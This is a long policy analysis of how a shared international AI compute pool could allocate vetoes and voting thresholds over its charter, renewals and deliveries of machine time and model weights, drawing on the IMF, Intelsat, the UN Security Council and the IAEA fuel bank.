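A veto over renewal is unusually strong because its holder can end an arrangement without proposing anything or finding an ally, just by withholding consent until the deadline passes. A compute pool that renewed each member's service unanimously every year would give all its members this power. It might also lack the EU's workaround, which depended on a second treaty article with a lower threshold and on a Commission willing to use it. Even a majority that can override a small member may be unwilling to override the one that hosts the shared assets. Hungary has only about 2% of the EU's population, and the other governments were far more careful with Belgium, which hosts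 most of the money. Diplomats told Liboreiro that outvoting Belgium on a plan to lend the assets to Ukraine would be politically unsustainable.

### The charter and each delivery

A dominant state has good reason to want a veto over the charter, the treaty that sets contributions, vote weights and the conditions for supply. If the others could rewrite those terms, they might double its contribution or admit its main rival, so L would be very large. The permanent members of the Security Council have this protection in addition to their everyday veto, because no amendment to the UN Charter takes effect until all five ratify it.

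A veto over each delivery protects the dominant state from much less. When deciding on deliveries, the other members can do only what it agreed to when it signed, and giving one of them machine time takes a few hours on the chips away from it. The smaller states pay in to be sure of supply, and a pool that can refuse them in a crisis may not be worth the contribution. The participation argument therefore counts both for and against a delivery veto.

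The number of votes also matters. Suppose ten states must all agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing at any one vote. A single vote on the charter succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If an eleventh state then needs the consent of all ten for every new model, and a model appears every six months, its chance of receiving all of them for five years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real refusals are not independent, since a hostile neighbour will refuse every time, so most members would do better than 37% and a few would do much worse.

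Model weights are the hardest case, because one bad delivery could do as much harm as a bad amendment. The dominant state could still get much of its protection from the charter by insisting on a list of the models that may leave the custodian and on security standards for recipients, and by keeping a veto over changes to both. But it could no longer refuse a qualifying member that it had come to distrust since signing, and some governments would not accept that for their best models.

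The rules also need to stop the dominant state from turning its veto over charter changes into a veto over delivery. It could do so by declaring each new model a change to the charter, much as the Soviet Union used its power over what counted as "procedural" to block a sub-committee in 1948. To prevent this, the founders could have an official from outside the dominant state classify each proposal, and let the ruling stand unless a set majority overturned it.

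## Weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund

The IMF gives its dominant state a veto over the charter and over the size of the common fund, but not over any single loan. Its record can therefore help show whether a state that gives up its veto over deliveries can still stop one.

### From quotas to votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy and determines how much it pays in. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus votes based on its quota (IMF 2024). Each 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota brings one vote. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.36 in April 2026. It is also a reserve asset that the Fund creates and distributes to members, who can exchange it for hard currency.

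Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The United States has the same number of basic votes, but its quota of about 83 billion SDRs gives it about 830,000 more. Basic votes therefore help small members only a little, reducing the American share from 17.4% of quotas to 16.49% of votes.

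Japan has 6.14% of the votes, China 6.08%, Germany 5.31%, and France and the United Kingdom 4.03% each, according to Chandrasekhar and Ghosh's *The United States and the Bretton Woods Twins*. An Executive Board of 25 directors approves loans and runs the Fund from day to day. The largest contributors have a director each. Most other states form groups that share a director, who has to cast all of the group's votes the same way even if its members disagree. The Board of Governors, made up mostly of finance ministers and central bank heads, keeps the biggest decisions for itself.

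The Fund uses three majorities. In the table, the list of special majorities comes from the IMF (2016), and the rule for loans comes from Mountford's *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund* (2008).

| Majority | Share of what | Examples of decisions | Can the US block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | votes cast | individual loans, choice of Managing Director | no |
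| 70% | all votes | interest charged on loans, postponing a repayment, suspending a member's voting rights | no |
| 85% | all votes | quota changes, SDR allocations, gold sales, expelling a member, amending the charter | yes |

Blocking a decision that requires 85% of the votes takes more than 15%, and the United States has about 16.5%. To block a decision that requires 70%, it would need partners, for example Japan, Germany and France. Even with those three and the United Kingdom, it would have 36% of the votes, which is too few to defeat a loan that everyone else supported. Abstentions count as votes against when the threshold is 70% or 85%, but they are left out of the count when the Board votes on a loan.

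### How the veto survived a shrinking share

The Fund's original charter required 80% of the votes for quota changes and amendments. The United States began with about a third of the votes, well above the 20% it had to exceed to veto them. Its share fell as other economies grew and more states joined. An amendment in 1969 set the threshold at 85% for SDR allocations and general quota changes, and another in the late 1970s extended it to changes in the charter. By 1999, according to Leech's figures, the United States had 17.55% of the votes, which was enough for a veto only because the threshold was now 85%.

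The six members of the European Economic Community also wanted the threshold raised to 85% in 1969, because together they had slightly more than 15% of the votes and would gain a joint veto. Today Japan, China and Germany could together block a decision in the same way. The United States can also protect its own veto, because any new quotas that would reduce its share to 15% need an 85% majority. Founders of an AI pool who cap the largest member's votes would have to protect the threshold too, or a later amendment could restore the veto.

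The United States can use this veto simply by not acting. In December 2023 the Board of Governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would leave their relative shares unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without it the total would have reached only about 82.6% even if every other member had consented.

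Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress to authorise the quota increase, but by December 2025 Congress had not done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). In April 2026 the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, told reporters she was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. The Executive Board later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. It can extend a deadline by a simple majority, which keeps the offer open but brings in no money. Congress took more than five years to approve an earlier quota reform, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*.

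An AI pool that needs its largest member's consent to expand would face the same risk if that consent required a legislature's approval. Expansion could stall because the legislature never voted, even if it had no dispute with the other members.

### Money that needs no approval

The IMF's charter also gives members a right to supply that no majority can refuse, which is the right to draw on their reserve tranche. A member normally pays a quarter of its quota in SDRs or widely used foreign currencies and the rest in its own currency. Its reserve tranche is the part of the quota that the Fund does not hold in that member's own currency. The tranche shrinks when the member draws on it and grows when the Fund lends the member's currency to others.

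Article V, section 3 of the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* requires the Fund to examine requests for its money, but exempts requests for the reserve tranche from challenge. The member has to state that it needs the money for its external payments or reserves, and nobody may dispute the statement. It doesn't have to negotiate a programme, win a vote or repay the money on a schedule.

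The Board has many chances to refuse an ordinary loan. The borrower agrees to economic reforms, and the Fund pays in instalments after checking that the borrower has carried them out. The Board approved Ghana's programme in May 2023. By December 2025 it had completed five reviews and released about $2.8 billion, including $365 million after the fifth, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) for 15 January. A government that failed to stop the original loan could try again at each review.

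The Flexible Credit Line, which the Fund created in 2009, falls between the two. A country with a strong economic record applies before it is in trouble, and the Board decides by the usual simple majority whether it qualifies. The country can then draw the money at any time during the next one or two years without accepting further reforms. Mexico's line of $24 billion was the Fund's largest active programme in November 2025. Because the Board votes before a crisis, the applicant has time to answer objections and look for other lenders. The protection ends when the line expires, because renewal needs a new decision.

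| Form of supply | Board decision before the first payment | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve tranche | none | none |
| Flexible Credit Line | yes, before a crisis | at renewal, and a review midway through a two-year line |
| Ordinary loan | yes, usually during a crisis | before most instalments |

The reserve tranche is acceptable to a dominant state partly because it is small. Venezuela's was worth less than $350 million in July 2026, far less than Mexico's credit line. An AI pool could offer something similar by letting each member use a quarter of its annual machine time without approval. This would not work for model weights, because a quarter of a model is useless and a whole copy gives the member everything.

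### Requests that never reach a vote

A government that wants an ordinary loan first negotiates a programme with the Fund's staff. The Managing Director heads the staff and also chairs the Board. Mountford explains that management formally brings the request to the Board only when satisfied that the programme fits the Fund's policies and is likely to be approved. A request can therefore fail without any director voting against it. The director who represents the applicant can complain about the delay, but without a negotiated programme the Board has little to approve.

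No single state formally controls this process. The Managing Director owes a duty to the Fund alone and votes only to break a tie. But by informal convention, the Managing Director has always been European and the first deputy American, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Governance*. The largest shareholders thus know people in the management that decides whether a request is ready.

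The Board rarely takes a formal vote on a proposal. The chair judges the sense of the meeting while the Fund's secretary keeps an informal count of the votes. Directors know who would win a vote, so the weights matter even when none is held. Directors also circulate written positions beforehand, which has shortened the meetings. According to Mountford, the Board spent 133 hours on 64 items about loans in 2001, but only 67 hours on 60 in 2005.

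In March 2020 Iran asked the IMF for about $5 billion from the Rapid Financing Instrument, an emergency facility that does not require a full reform programme. It was Iran's first request for IMF money since the early 1960s. American officials said publicly that they would oppose it. The Fund said it was assessing the request, but the Board never voted on it. In the same months the Board approved emergency finance for more than 70 other countries.

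The United States could not have defeated the loan to Iran with its own votes, so this looks like a case of blocking without a veto, but the evidence does not prove it. The Fund had not lent to Iran for decades and had to judge its finances, and American sanctions would have made any transfer difficult. Management may also have doubted the application or expected several large shareholders to oppose it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because a request that stays with the staff leaves no public record of who stopped it.

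### When nobody may speak for the member

Venezuela also asked for $5 billion in March 2020. The Fund refused the same day, saying that its members did not agree on who governed the country. The United States and more than 50 other states had recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, while others continued to deal with Nicolás Maduro.

The IMF decides which government to recognise by looking at which one its members recognise or deal with in their own relations, without a Board vote. It acts when members with more than half of the total voting power accept the same government, so states that have taken no position have the same effect as states that refuse. The United States cannot prevent a majority alone, but it needs fewer active allies to prevent one than to defeat a loan. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh put European countries' share of the votes at more than 20% and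 say that these countries have tended to side with Washington. Together with the United States and Japan, they would have about 43%, so a few undecided governments would be enough to keep a state without a recognised government.

Venezuela still owned its reserve tranche, and nobody may challenge a member's right to draw on it, but the Fund recognized no government from which it could accept a request. Venezuela also could not use its share of the $650 billion in SDRs that the Fund distributed in August 2021, as Phenomenal World's *Lift the Siege* (2026) describes.

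After American forces removed Maduro in January 2026, the Trump administration backed Delcy Rodríguez as acting president and pressed the IMF to resume work with Venezuela, according to the Washington Examiner's *IMF resumes relations with Venezuelan authorities for first time since 2019* (2026). On 16 April the IMF (2026) announced that members with a majority of the votes were now dealing with the Rodríguez government. The World Bank (2026) resumed relations the same day, citing the result of the IMF's poll of its members, so one test of recognition controlled access to both institutions.

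In June two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela. The government drew $346 million from its reserve tranche the following month, according to Nukta's *Venezuela quake death toll exceeds 5,000 as IMF releases funds*. Its SDRs, worth about $4.5 billion, were harder to use. An IMF spokeswoman said in May that Venezuela had access to them, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) for 14 May. But in July she did not confirm reports that the Fund had authorised their use, according to IntelliNews' *IMF confirms Georgieva-Rodríguez talks on Venezuela reserves* (2026). SDRs must also be exchanged for dollars or euros before they can pay for much, and the IMF (2026) describes that exchange as voluntary for other members, so Venezuela would need to find a member willing to make it.

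An AI pool's charter would need to state who may claim a member's share when two governments both say they represent it. If the pool waits for a majority to recognise one of them, supply stops, perhaps for years. The pool could avoid this by serving the last recognised government until a majority chooses another, but it might then be supplying people who have just seized power or lost an election. As a compromise, it could keep hospitals and other civilian users connected while freezing any transfer of model weights.

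### Influence without a majority

Iran and Venezuela are unusual cases, and both were in open conflict with Washington. Statistical studies look for political influence across many borrowers. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) covers up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Countries that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, whose votes the major powers might want, received about 30% fewer loan conditions than countries that did not.

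Allies of the United States may differ from other borrowers in many ways that could explain their better terms, including how badly they need money. The design reduces this problem by using temporary Council seats, which change hands every two years, partly by regional rotation, and so are less likely to follow from a country's economic troubles. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), an earlier study by the same three economists and political scientists, used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that Council members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes.

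Neither result isolates the influence of the United States, because France, the United Kingdom and other large shareholders also care about votes in the Security Council. The studies also detect favours more easily than refusals, because the data on loan conditions include countries that got easy terms but not those whose requests never got past IMF staff.

The record of American votes at the development banks seems to support the opposite view. The US Treasury publishes its positions on their loans, and many that it declined to support went ahead. The United States has 15.83% of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm, which also approves loans by simple majority. In April 2010 it abstained on a $3.75 billion loan to South Africa, most of it for a coal-fired power station, and the Board approved the loan. In December 2019 it objected to the World Bank's multi-year lending plan for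 China, and the bank adopted the plan anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can direct American representatives to vote against particular kinds of programme. Some of these votes may therefore have been cast more out of legal duty than in a serious attempt to stop the lending.

These approvals show that a dominant state can repeatedly lose votes on deliveries without leaving the institution. That weakens the argument that such a state will join only if it can veto everything. But the approvals are little guide to how often it gets its way before a vote. Staff usually bring forward loans that they expect to pass, so the record leaves out any that American objections stopped earlier. The United States can therefore influence loan terms and still lose recorded votes.

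Other members can also object informally. In the autumn of 2024 the IMF indefinitely postponed its first planned official visit to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after several European countries reportedly objected. The visit was for economic monitoring and involved no loan, but its postponement suggests that a group of members can stop ordinary work without voting it down.

An AI pool could limit this kind of blocking by giving its staff 60 days to send a complete request to the council. After that, the request would go to the council automatically, with the staff's written objections. The council might still refuse it, but the members responsible would have to do so openly.

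### Blocking the money behind the loans

The United States can also restrict lending through the money the Fund borrows. When quotas are not enough, the IMF can turn to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), which are credit lines from a group of its members. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh put the total at 360.8 billion SDRs, of which the United States has pledged 56.4 billion, or about 15.6%.

The Managing Director proposes an activation, which needs the agreement of participants with 85% of the credit lines eligible to vote and the approval of the Executive Board. The United States has more than 15% of that total, so it can block an activation alone. Doing so would keep the Fund from using the other participants' 304 billion SDRs as well as the American 56.4 billion. For part of the American money, the U.S. Code also requires the Treasury Secretary to certify before activation that the Fund needs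 the extra resources to protect the international monetary system and has fully explored other sources.

So a member that cannot stop a loan may be able to stop its funding. But activating the Fund's credit lines increases the money available for lending in general, so blocking an activation would hurt every country that needed help, including American allies. The power to block also matters only when the Fund's other money runs short. The Fund kept these credit lines activated from 2011 to 2016, after the global financial crisis. In late 2025, its staff described the Fund as adequately resourced for the time being, after most of the countries that lend to it under separate bilateral agreements had extended those agreements. A refusal would do the most damage in a crisis that struck many members at once.

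The stalled quota increase makes this power more important. The reform would raise quotas by half and reduce the credit lines, so the Fund would rely less on money that the United States can block alone and more on quota money, which the Board lends by simple majority. Until Congress acts, more of the Fund's lending capacity remains subject to the 85% threshold.

A compute pool could create the same problem if it owned enough chips for normal use but relied on members' pledges when demand surged. A simple majority could approve a member's request, but the dominant state could then block activation of the pledged chips. To prevent this, the pool could let any state withhold its own pledged chips while the others activated theirs. The pool would still lose a large share of the extra capacity if the dominant state withheld its chips, but that state could no longer stop the other members from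 sharing theirs.

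## Capped votes and a second way to pass at Intelsat

The IMF has preserved the American veto by raising the voting threshold as the American share of the votes shrank. At Intelsat, the United States had a wider veto that covered every decision, but in 1971 it agreed to rules that ended that veto.

Each Intelsat member's share of the costs and votes depended on how much it used the satellite network or expected to use it. Many governments named a telephone company or a ministry to vote for them. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress, voted for the United States.

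### The 1964 rules

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists each founder's quota, which determined its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61%, fifteen European members had a combined 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. The interim committee that made decisions had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was normally enough, so Comsat, which held the US votes, could pass or defeat an ordinary proposal alone.

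For fourteen kinds of decision, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the financial terms for new members. With the United States at 61%, these decisions needed 73.5%. The other members together had 39%, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States, and the United States needed at least 12.5 points from them.

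For four of these subjects, the required margin over the largest vote fell to 8.5 points if the committee failed to decide within 60 days. The four were the type of satellite for basic global coverage, and the budget items, contracts and launches needed for the early network. The table shows who could block a decision at the original quotas.

| Decision | Votes needed | US alone | All Europeans together | Canada, Australia and Japan together |
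|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | majority of votes cast | can block | cannot | cannot |
| Listed | 73.5% | can block | can block | cannot |
| Four listed subjects, after 60 days | 69.5% | can block | cannot | cannot |

At the higher margin, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely. After 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 more points, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. On the subjects most likely to hold up construction, Europe could therefore delay a decision for two months but not block it. Forethought notes that the Americans had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the European bloc.

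The United States had no votes to spare, however. If the Europeans stayed together and Japan joined them with its 2%, the United States fell short even after 60 days. The falling threshold therefore took bargaining power from the large European members and gave some of it to three smaller allies. It never weakened the United States, because the treaty measured the margin from the largest member's own vote. The Europeans could still indefinitely block changes to charges, standards for ground stations and terms for newcomers.

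An AI pool could use the same device against its largest member. In the six-member pool described earlier, A has a veto at a threshold of 67% but not at 60%. If the threshold dropped from 67% to 60% after 60 days, A could delay a delivery but would need an ally to prevent it. Two months is a long time for a member under cyberattack, so urgent requests would need a shorter period.

### Ground stations and new members

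Intelsat's closest equivalent to a supply decision was the approval of an earth station, the ground installation that a country needed to send and receive signals. No station could use the satellites until the committee approved it. The list of fourteen covered general standards for stations but not the approval of individual ones, so Comsat could refuse any country's station or approve it over the objections of all the other members.

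The committee had to consider technical matters such as the station's characteristics and the limits on sharing a satellite, which made a political refusal harder to justify. Once it had approved a station, it had to allot the capacity the station's users requested, as far as was feasible. The committee therefore had the most power to refuse before a country was connected.

New members reduced every founder's quota in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%), close to the floor of 50.5% that Forethought gives. Because the required margins stayed fixed in points, growth could also weaken the other founders. If newcomers held the full 17% and had seats on the committee, the United States could get the 12.5 points it needed from them alone. The other founders would have about 32% of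 the votes and could no longer block a listed decision, even by voting together. A pool that expects to grow should instead set such a margin as a share of the other members' votes.

### Article IX, clause by clause

The members replaced these rules with a permanent agreement, which opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. Article IX of the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out the voting rules of the new Board of Governors. The Board had about 20 governors, each representing a large user or a group of smaller ones, and up to five more for regional groups of at least five members, regardless of how much they used the satellites. Each governor's votes depended mainly on international traffic, so a country could not gain votes by moving most of its domestic calls onto the system.

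No Intelsat governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. Suppose a member's use of the system entitles its governor to 50% of the votes on a board of 24. That governor casts 40%, and the other 23 each receive about 0.43 percentage points. This increases the voting strength of a governor with 1% of the votes by about 43%, and that of a governor with 10% by about 4%.

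The United States kept its veto under the cap, because a weighted decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a member with 40% could block that alone. But the cap made it harder for the largest member to pass its own proposals. With 40% of the votes, it needed another 26.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, compared with 16.7 if it had held 50%.

What ended the veto was a second way to pass a decision. If the governors could not agree unanimously on a question of substance, they could adopt a proposal in either of two ways:

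- by weight, with at least four governors in favour who together held at least two-thirds of all the votes;
- by number, with all the governors but three in favour, whatever their votes.

On a board of 24, passing a proposal the second way requires 21 governors to vote yes. Suppose governor A has 40% of the votes, B has 12%, C has 8%, D has 5%, and each of the other 20 governors has 1.75%. The table shows the result when different groups vote no and everyone else votes yes.

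| Voting no | Their votes | Governors in favour | Passes by weight? | Passes by number? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 23 | no | yes | passes |
| A, B and C | 60% | 21 | no | yes | passes |
| A and three small governors | 45.25% | 20 | no | no | blocked |
| B, C, D and one small governor | 26.75% | 20 | yes | no | passes |
| B, C, D and five small governors | 33.75% | 16 | no | no | blocked |
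| 19 small governors | 33.25% | 5 | yes | no | passes |

A needs three allies to block a decision, however few votes they hold. Without A, blocking takes eight governors, because a blocking group normally needs at least four members and more than a third of the votes. But if three governors held two-thirds of the votes between them, they still could not pass a decision by themselves, so the other 21 could block it without holding more than a third.

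The last row shows how much power the largest members kept. A, B, C, D and one small governor can pass a decision against the other 19. The 21 governors other than A, B and C hold only 40% of the votes, but they can also pass a decision if they all agree. The EU Council's later rule that a blocking minority needs four states works the same way, though the 24-member board is smaller.

The number of governors on each side therefore matters most to a member seeking supply when A objects. The applicant then needs the support of 20 other governors, while A can block the request by winning over only three. The 1971 agreement also left the Board less to decide about any one country. A yearly Meeting of Signatories, in which each member had one vote, acted on the Board's recommendations to set general rules for approving stations, allotting capacity and fixing charges. All users paid the same rate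 for the same type of service.

### Absent governors and the chair

A large member that cannot win a vote may try to prevent the meeting. Under the 1964 rules, a quorum needed 8.5 points more than the largest member's vote, so the committee could not meet without Comsat. The American draft of February 1969, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, would have set the quorum at two-thirds of the votes. Any member with more than a third of the votes could then have stopped a meeting by not attending.

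Article IX prevents this with a quorum rule in the same form as the voting rule. The Board can meet if a majority of the governors attend and hold at least two-thirds of the votes, or if all but three attend, however many votes they hold. On a board of 24, A and any two others could stay away and the remaining 21 could still meet.

Absent governors still make a decision harder to pass, because the Board counts support against its full membership. If A, B and C stay away, the 21 governors present hold 40% of the votes and must all vote yes for a proposal to pass. A gains no power by staying away instead of voting no, since blocking takes four governors either way. A compute pool could easily copy this rule, and would need it if its largest member were likely to walk out.

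On procedural questions, each governor had one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decided. The chair ruled on whether a question was procedural, and overruling the chair took two-thirds of the governors present and voting. On such a challenge, A had only one vote in 24 despite holding 40% of the weighted votes, so it could not repeat the Soviet Union's double veto in the Security Council.

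But the rule gave the chair considerable power. With all 24 governors voting, 16 had to oppose a ruling to overturn it, so the chair needed only nine supporters to uphold it. If the chair called a disputed allocation procedural, 13 governors could pass it regardless of their voting weight. The American draft would have let a simple majority of governors overturn the ruling. An AI pool that adopted the stricter rule would need to choose its chair carefully.

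### Did the rules affect decisions?

Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously under the interim rules. This is weak evidence that the voting rules did not matter. Members may have rarely disagreed, since all of them wanted a cheap and reliable network, but they also knew that Comsat held 61%, and a member that knows it will lose has little reason to insist on a vote. The rules probably affected decisions mainly through negotiation, because each side could judge from them how much it had to concede.

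American officials took the voting seriously. In a memorandum in the National Archives, they discuss how to instruct Comsat to vote on a European proposal for regional satellites. Comsat's John Johnson recommended voting for it, but an official named Miller was inclined to disagree. They would have had little reason to argue if the vote had been a formality. The episode also shows that Comsat, though a private company, did not simply vote as its managers wished.

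The Board acted against the United States near the end of Intelsat's time as an intergovernmental body. SpaceNews reported that the Board responded to a bill before the US Congress by taking steps to call an emergency meeting of all 143 members and set up an arbitration tribunal. The tribunal would examine whether the bill violated US obligations to Intelsat, and the United States could have been expelled if it did not correct a violation. The Board also told managers to search harder for a country other than the United States where the successor company could be based.

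The 1964 committee probably would not have done this, because Comsat could have defeated the proposal alone. But the episode does not directly test the rule that all governors but three can pass a decision. The American share may have fallen below a third by then, which would have let the others pass the proposal by weighted vote. A direct test would be a case where the largest member had more than a third of the votes, opposed a proposal and lost. Without one, the argument for the rule rests mostly on arithmetic, though the United States remained a member after accepting it.

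### Why the United States accepted

The United States first tried to keep its veto with a 1967 proposal that limited any member to 50% of the votes but required two-thirds for substantive decisions. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), a State Department paper written before the negotiations, reports that European governments wanted a rule under which the one, two or three members with the largest shares could never block or impose a decision by weight. Article IX met that demand by requiring four governors to block a decision and at least four to pass one.

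Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not obtain a permanent veto because the Europeans, and probably others, would object too strongly. On paper, however, it could have kept the old rules, including its veto, by refusing to sign a new agreement. The 1964 agreement remained in force until a new one replaced it, and the new one needed approval from members with at least two-thirds of the quotas, of which the United States had more than half.

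But the other members could leave on three months' notice, and a global network was of little use without them. As Forethought points out, other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. Doyle and Miller also recorded the argument that keeping the veto would alienate Europe and Latin America and discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. The smaller members therefore had more bargaining power than their votes gave them. Members of an AI pool would have similar power only if the dominant state needed something from them, such as chip-making equipment, electricity or customers.

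American officials also expected the loss to matter little. Doyle and Miller preferred a rule against vetoes by one or two members to a cut in American voting power, because the rule would leave the United States just as able to pass its own proposals. They thought the United States could almost always find at least two other members unwilling to overrule it on an important matter. The final terms were worse than they had hoped, because the United States needed three allies to block a proposal and also had to accept the 40% cap.

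In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, offered another reason why Comsat gave up its veto. Comsat knew that other countries' use of the satellites would grow faster than American use and reduce its share of the votes. It expected to lose the veto anyway, because even the two-thirds rule that the Americans had proposed would not preserve it once that share fell to a third or less.

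Timing also helped. According to Forethought, the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to accept less influence later in return for control at the start. The network had reached global coverage in 1969, two years before the members agreed to end the veto. Timing may help less in an AI pool, because the question of access comes up again with each new model, so a dominant state may never get past the decisions that matter most to it.

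Satellites were also an easier case than AI because armed forces built their own systems, so the United States could lose a vote at Intelsat without losing control of its military communications. A state that deposits model weights may not be able to separate civilian and military uses in this way.

### Management and launches

Doyle and Miller advised against giving up the veto without getting something in return, and suggested asking for an assurance that Comsat would remain the network's manager for a fixed number of years. Washburn recalled that the final agreement kept Comsat in charge of technical operations for six years, which was hard to obtain because other delegations wanted a faster handover. The outcome looks much like the trade Doyle and Miller proposed, but their advice does not prove that the two sides exchanged the veto for the six-year term.

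The contract covered negotiating and placing all satellite contracts, arranging launches and preparing plans for the Board, according to COMSAT (1974). Comsat kept real influence after losing its veto because it still prepared much of what the governors voted on. But the Board could reject its recommendations, and the contract was temporary, unlike the loss of the veto. Washburn thought Comsat's chairman at the time, James McCormack, took the result almost as a personal defeat.

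Control of launches gave the United States a stronger safeguard. Forethought describes the US government as having a monopoly on launch technology. The governors could approve a satellite over Comsat's objection, but they needed American help to launch it.

The Americans used their control of launches to bargain over regional satellites, which they feared would compete with Intelsat. In a letter published by the US State Department, an American official describes talking with a European minister, Lefèvre, about launch assurances. They mainly discussed what would happen if two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly, in which each country had one vote, found a regional system economically incompatible with the global one. The letter concerns rival systems rather than votes on the Board, so it does not show that control of launches persuaded the United States to give up its veto. That control probably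 made the decision easier, because a government that owned the only available rockets had less need of a veto to protect its interests.

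## Release by fixed criteria at the IAEA fuel bank

Intelsat's members ended the American veto, but their governors still voted on what to supply. The IAEA went further when it set up two reserves of reactor fuel. Its governing board voted on the conditions for release, and an official now decides whether each applicant meets them.

### One vote each on the Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states with one vote each. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need a simple majority of the yes and no votes, but setting the budget, changing the Board's own rules or appointing the Director General needs two-thirds of those votes. A tied proposal fails. The United States therefore has no veto. If all 35 members vote yes or no, a state needs 17 others to vote with it to defeat an ordinary proposal and 11 to defeat one that requires two-thirds.

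Governors seldom use these votes, because the Board traditionally decides by consensus, as Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, notes.

In November 2006 the Board itself decided on a request from Iran for technical help with the safety of a heavy-water research reactor it was building at Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but reactors of this type also produce plutonium suitable for weapons, and the Board had already asked Iran to reconsider the project. The Board approved the agency's programme of technical assistance by consensus and left Arak out. Because the agency needed the Board's approval to help, omitting the project was enough to refuse the request, and nobody had to win a vote against Iran.

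### The reserve in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium, which is less than 5% uranium-235, the fissile form. Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that an enrichment plant that produces this fuel can also make weapons material after fairly small changes. Governments that fear the spread of nuclear weapons therefore want few states to own such plants, but states without one fear that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. A guaranteed reserve could ease both fears, because a state that can count on imported fuel has less reason to enrich its own.

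The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, about enough for one full load of a typical large reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million for the fuel bank in 2006, and governments pledged another $100 million. The bank opened in October 2019, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA supplies fuel only to states under its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A member state can buy from the bank if it meets five criteria, which the IAEA lists as follows:

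- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get it on the market, from another state or by any similar means;
- the IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in that state;
- the Board has no issue about safeguards in that state under consideration;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the fuel.

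The state applies to the Director General, who judges whether it meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The state then signs a supply agreement, based on a model the Board approved in advance, and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders, and a train takes them to a facility that can convert the uranium into fuel. The state takes ownership of the uranium at Ulba and bears the risks of the journey.

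The IAEA's agreement with its host, published in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), adds a delay. It requires the IAEA to send Kazakhstan, at least 90 days ahead, a list of the property it plans to export. Three months may matter little to a power plant that refuels every year or two, but a state that needed an AI model to repel a cyberattack could not wait that long.

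The Board does not vote in this procedure. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) explains that the Russian reserve also avoids a Board vote because the Board may include the states that cut off the applicant's commercial supply, and those states might try to block the reserve as well.

### How the Board gave up its vote

The Board first agreed to such a procedure in November 2009, when Russia offered to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia for the IAEA to distribute. The plan had stalled at the Board's June meeting and made little progress by September, so Russia set aside the custom of consensus and asked for a vote. The plan passed by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions and one state absent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt,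 Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. The plan received 74% of the votes cast, enough for a two-thirds majority, but under consensus any of the eight could have blocked it.

The objectors feared for their rights under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They worried that once fuel was guaranteed, the suppliers might argue that nobody else needed an enrichment plant. Yudin also mentions a suspicion that the suppliers wanted to form a cartel and corner the market. The Board's resolution declared that the reserve would not affect any state's rights, but the eight still voted against it.

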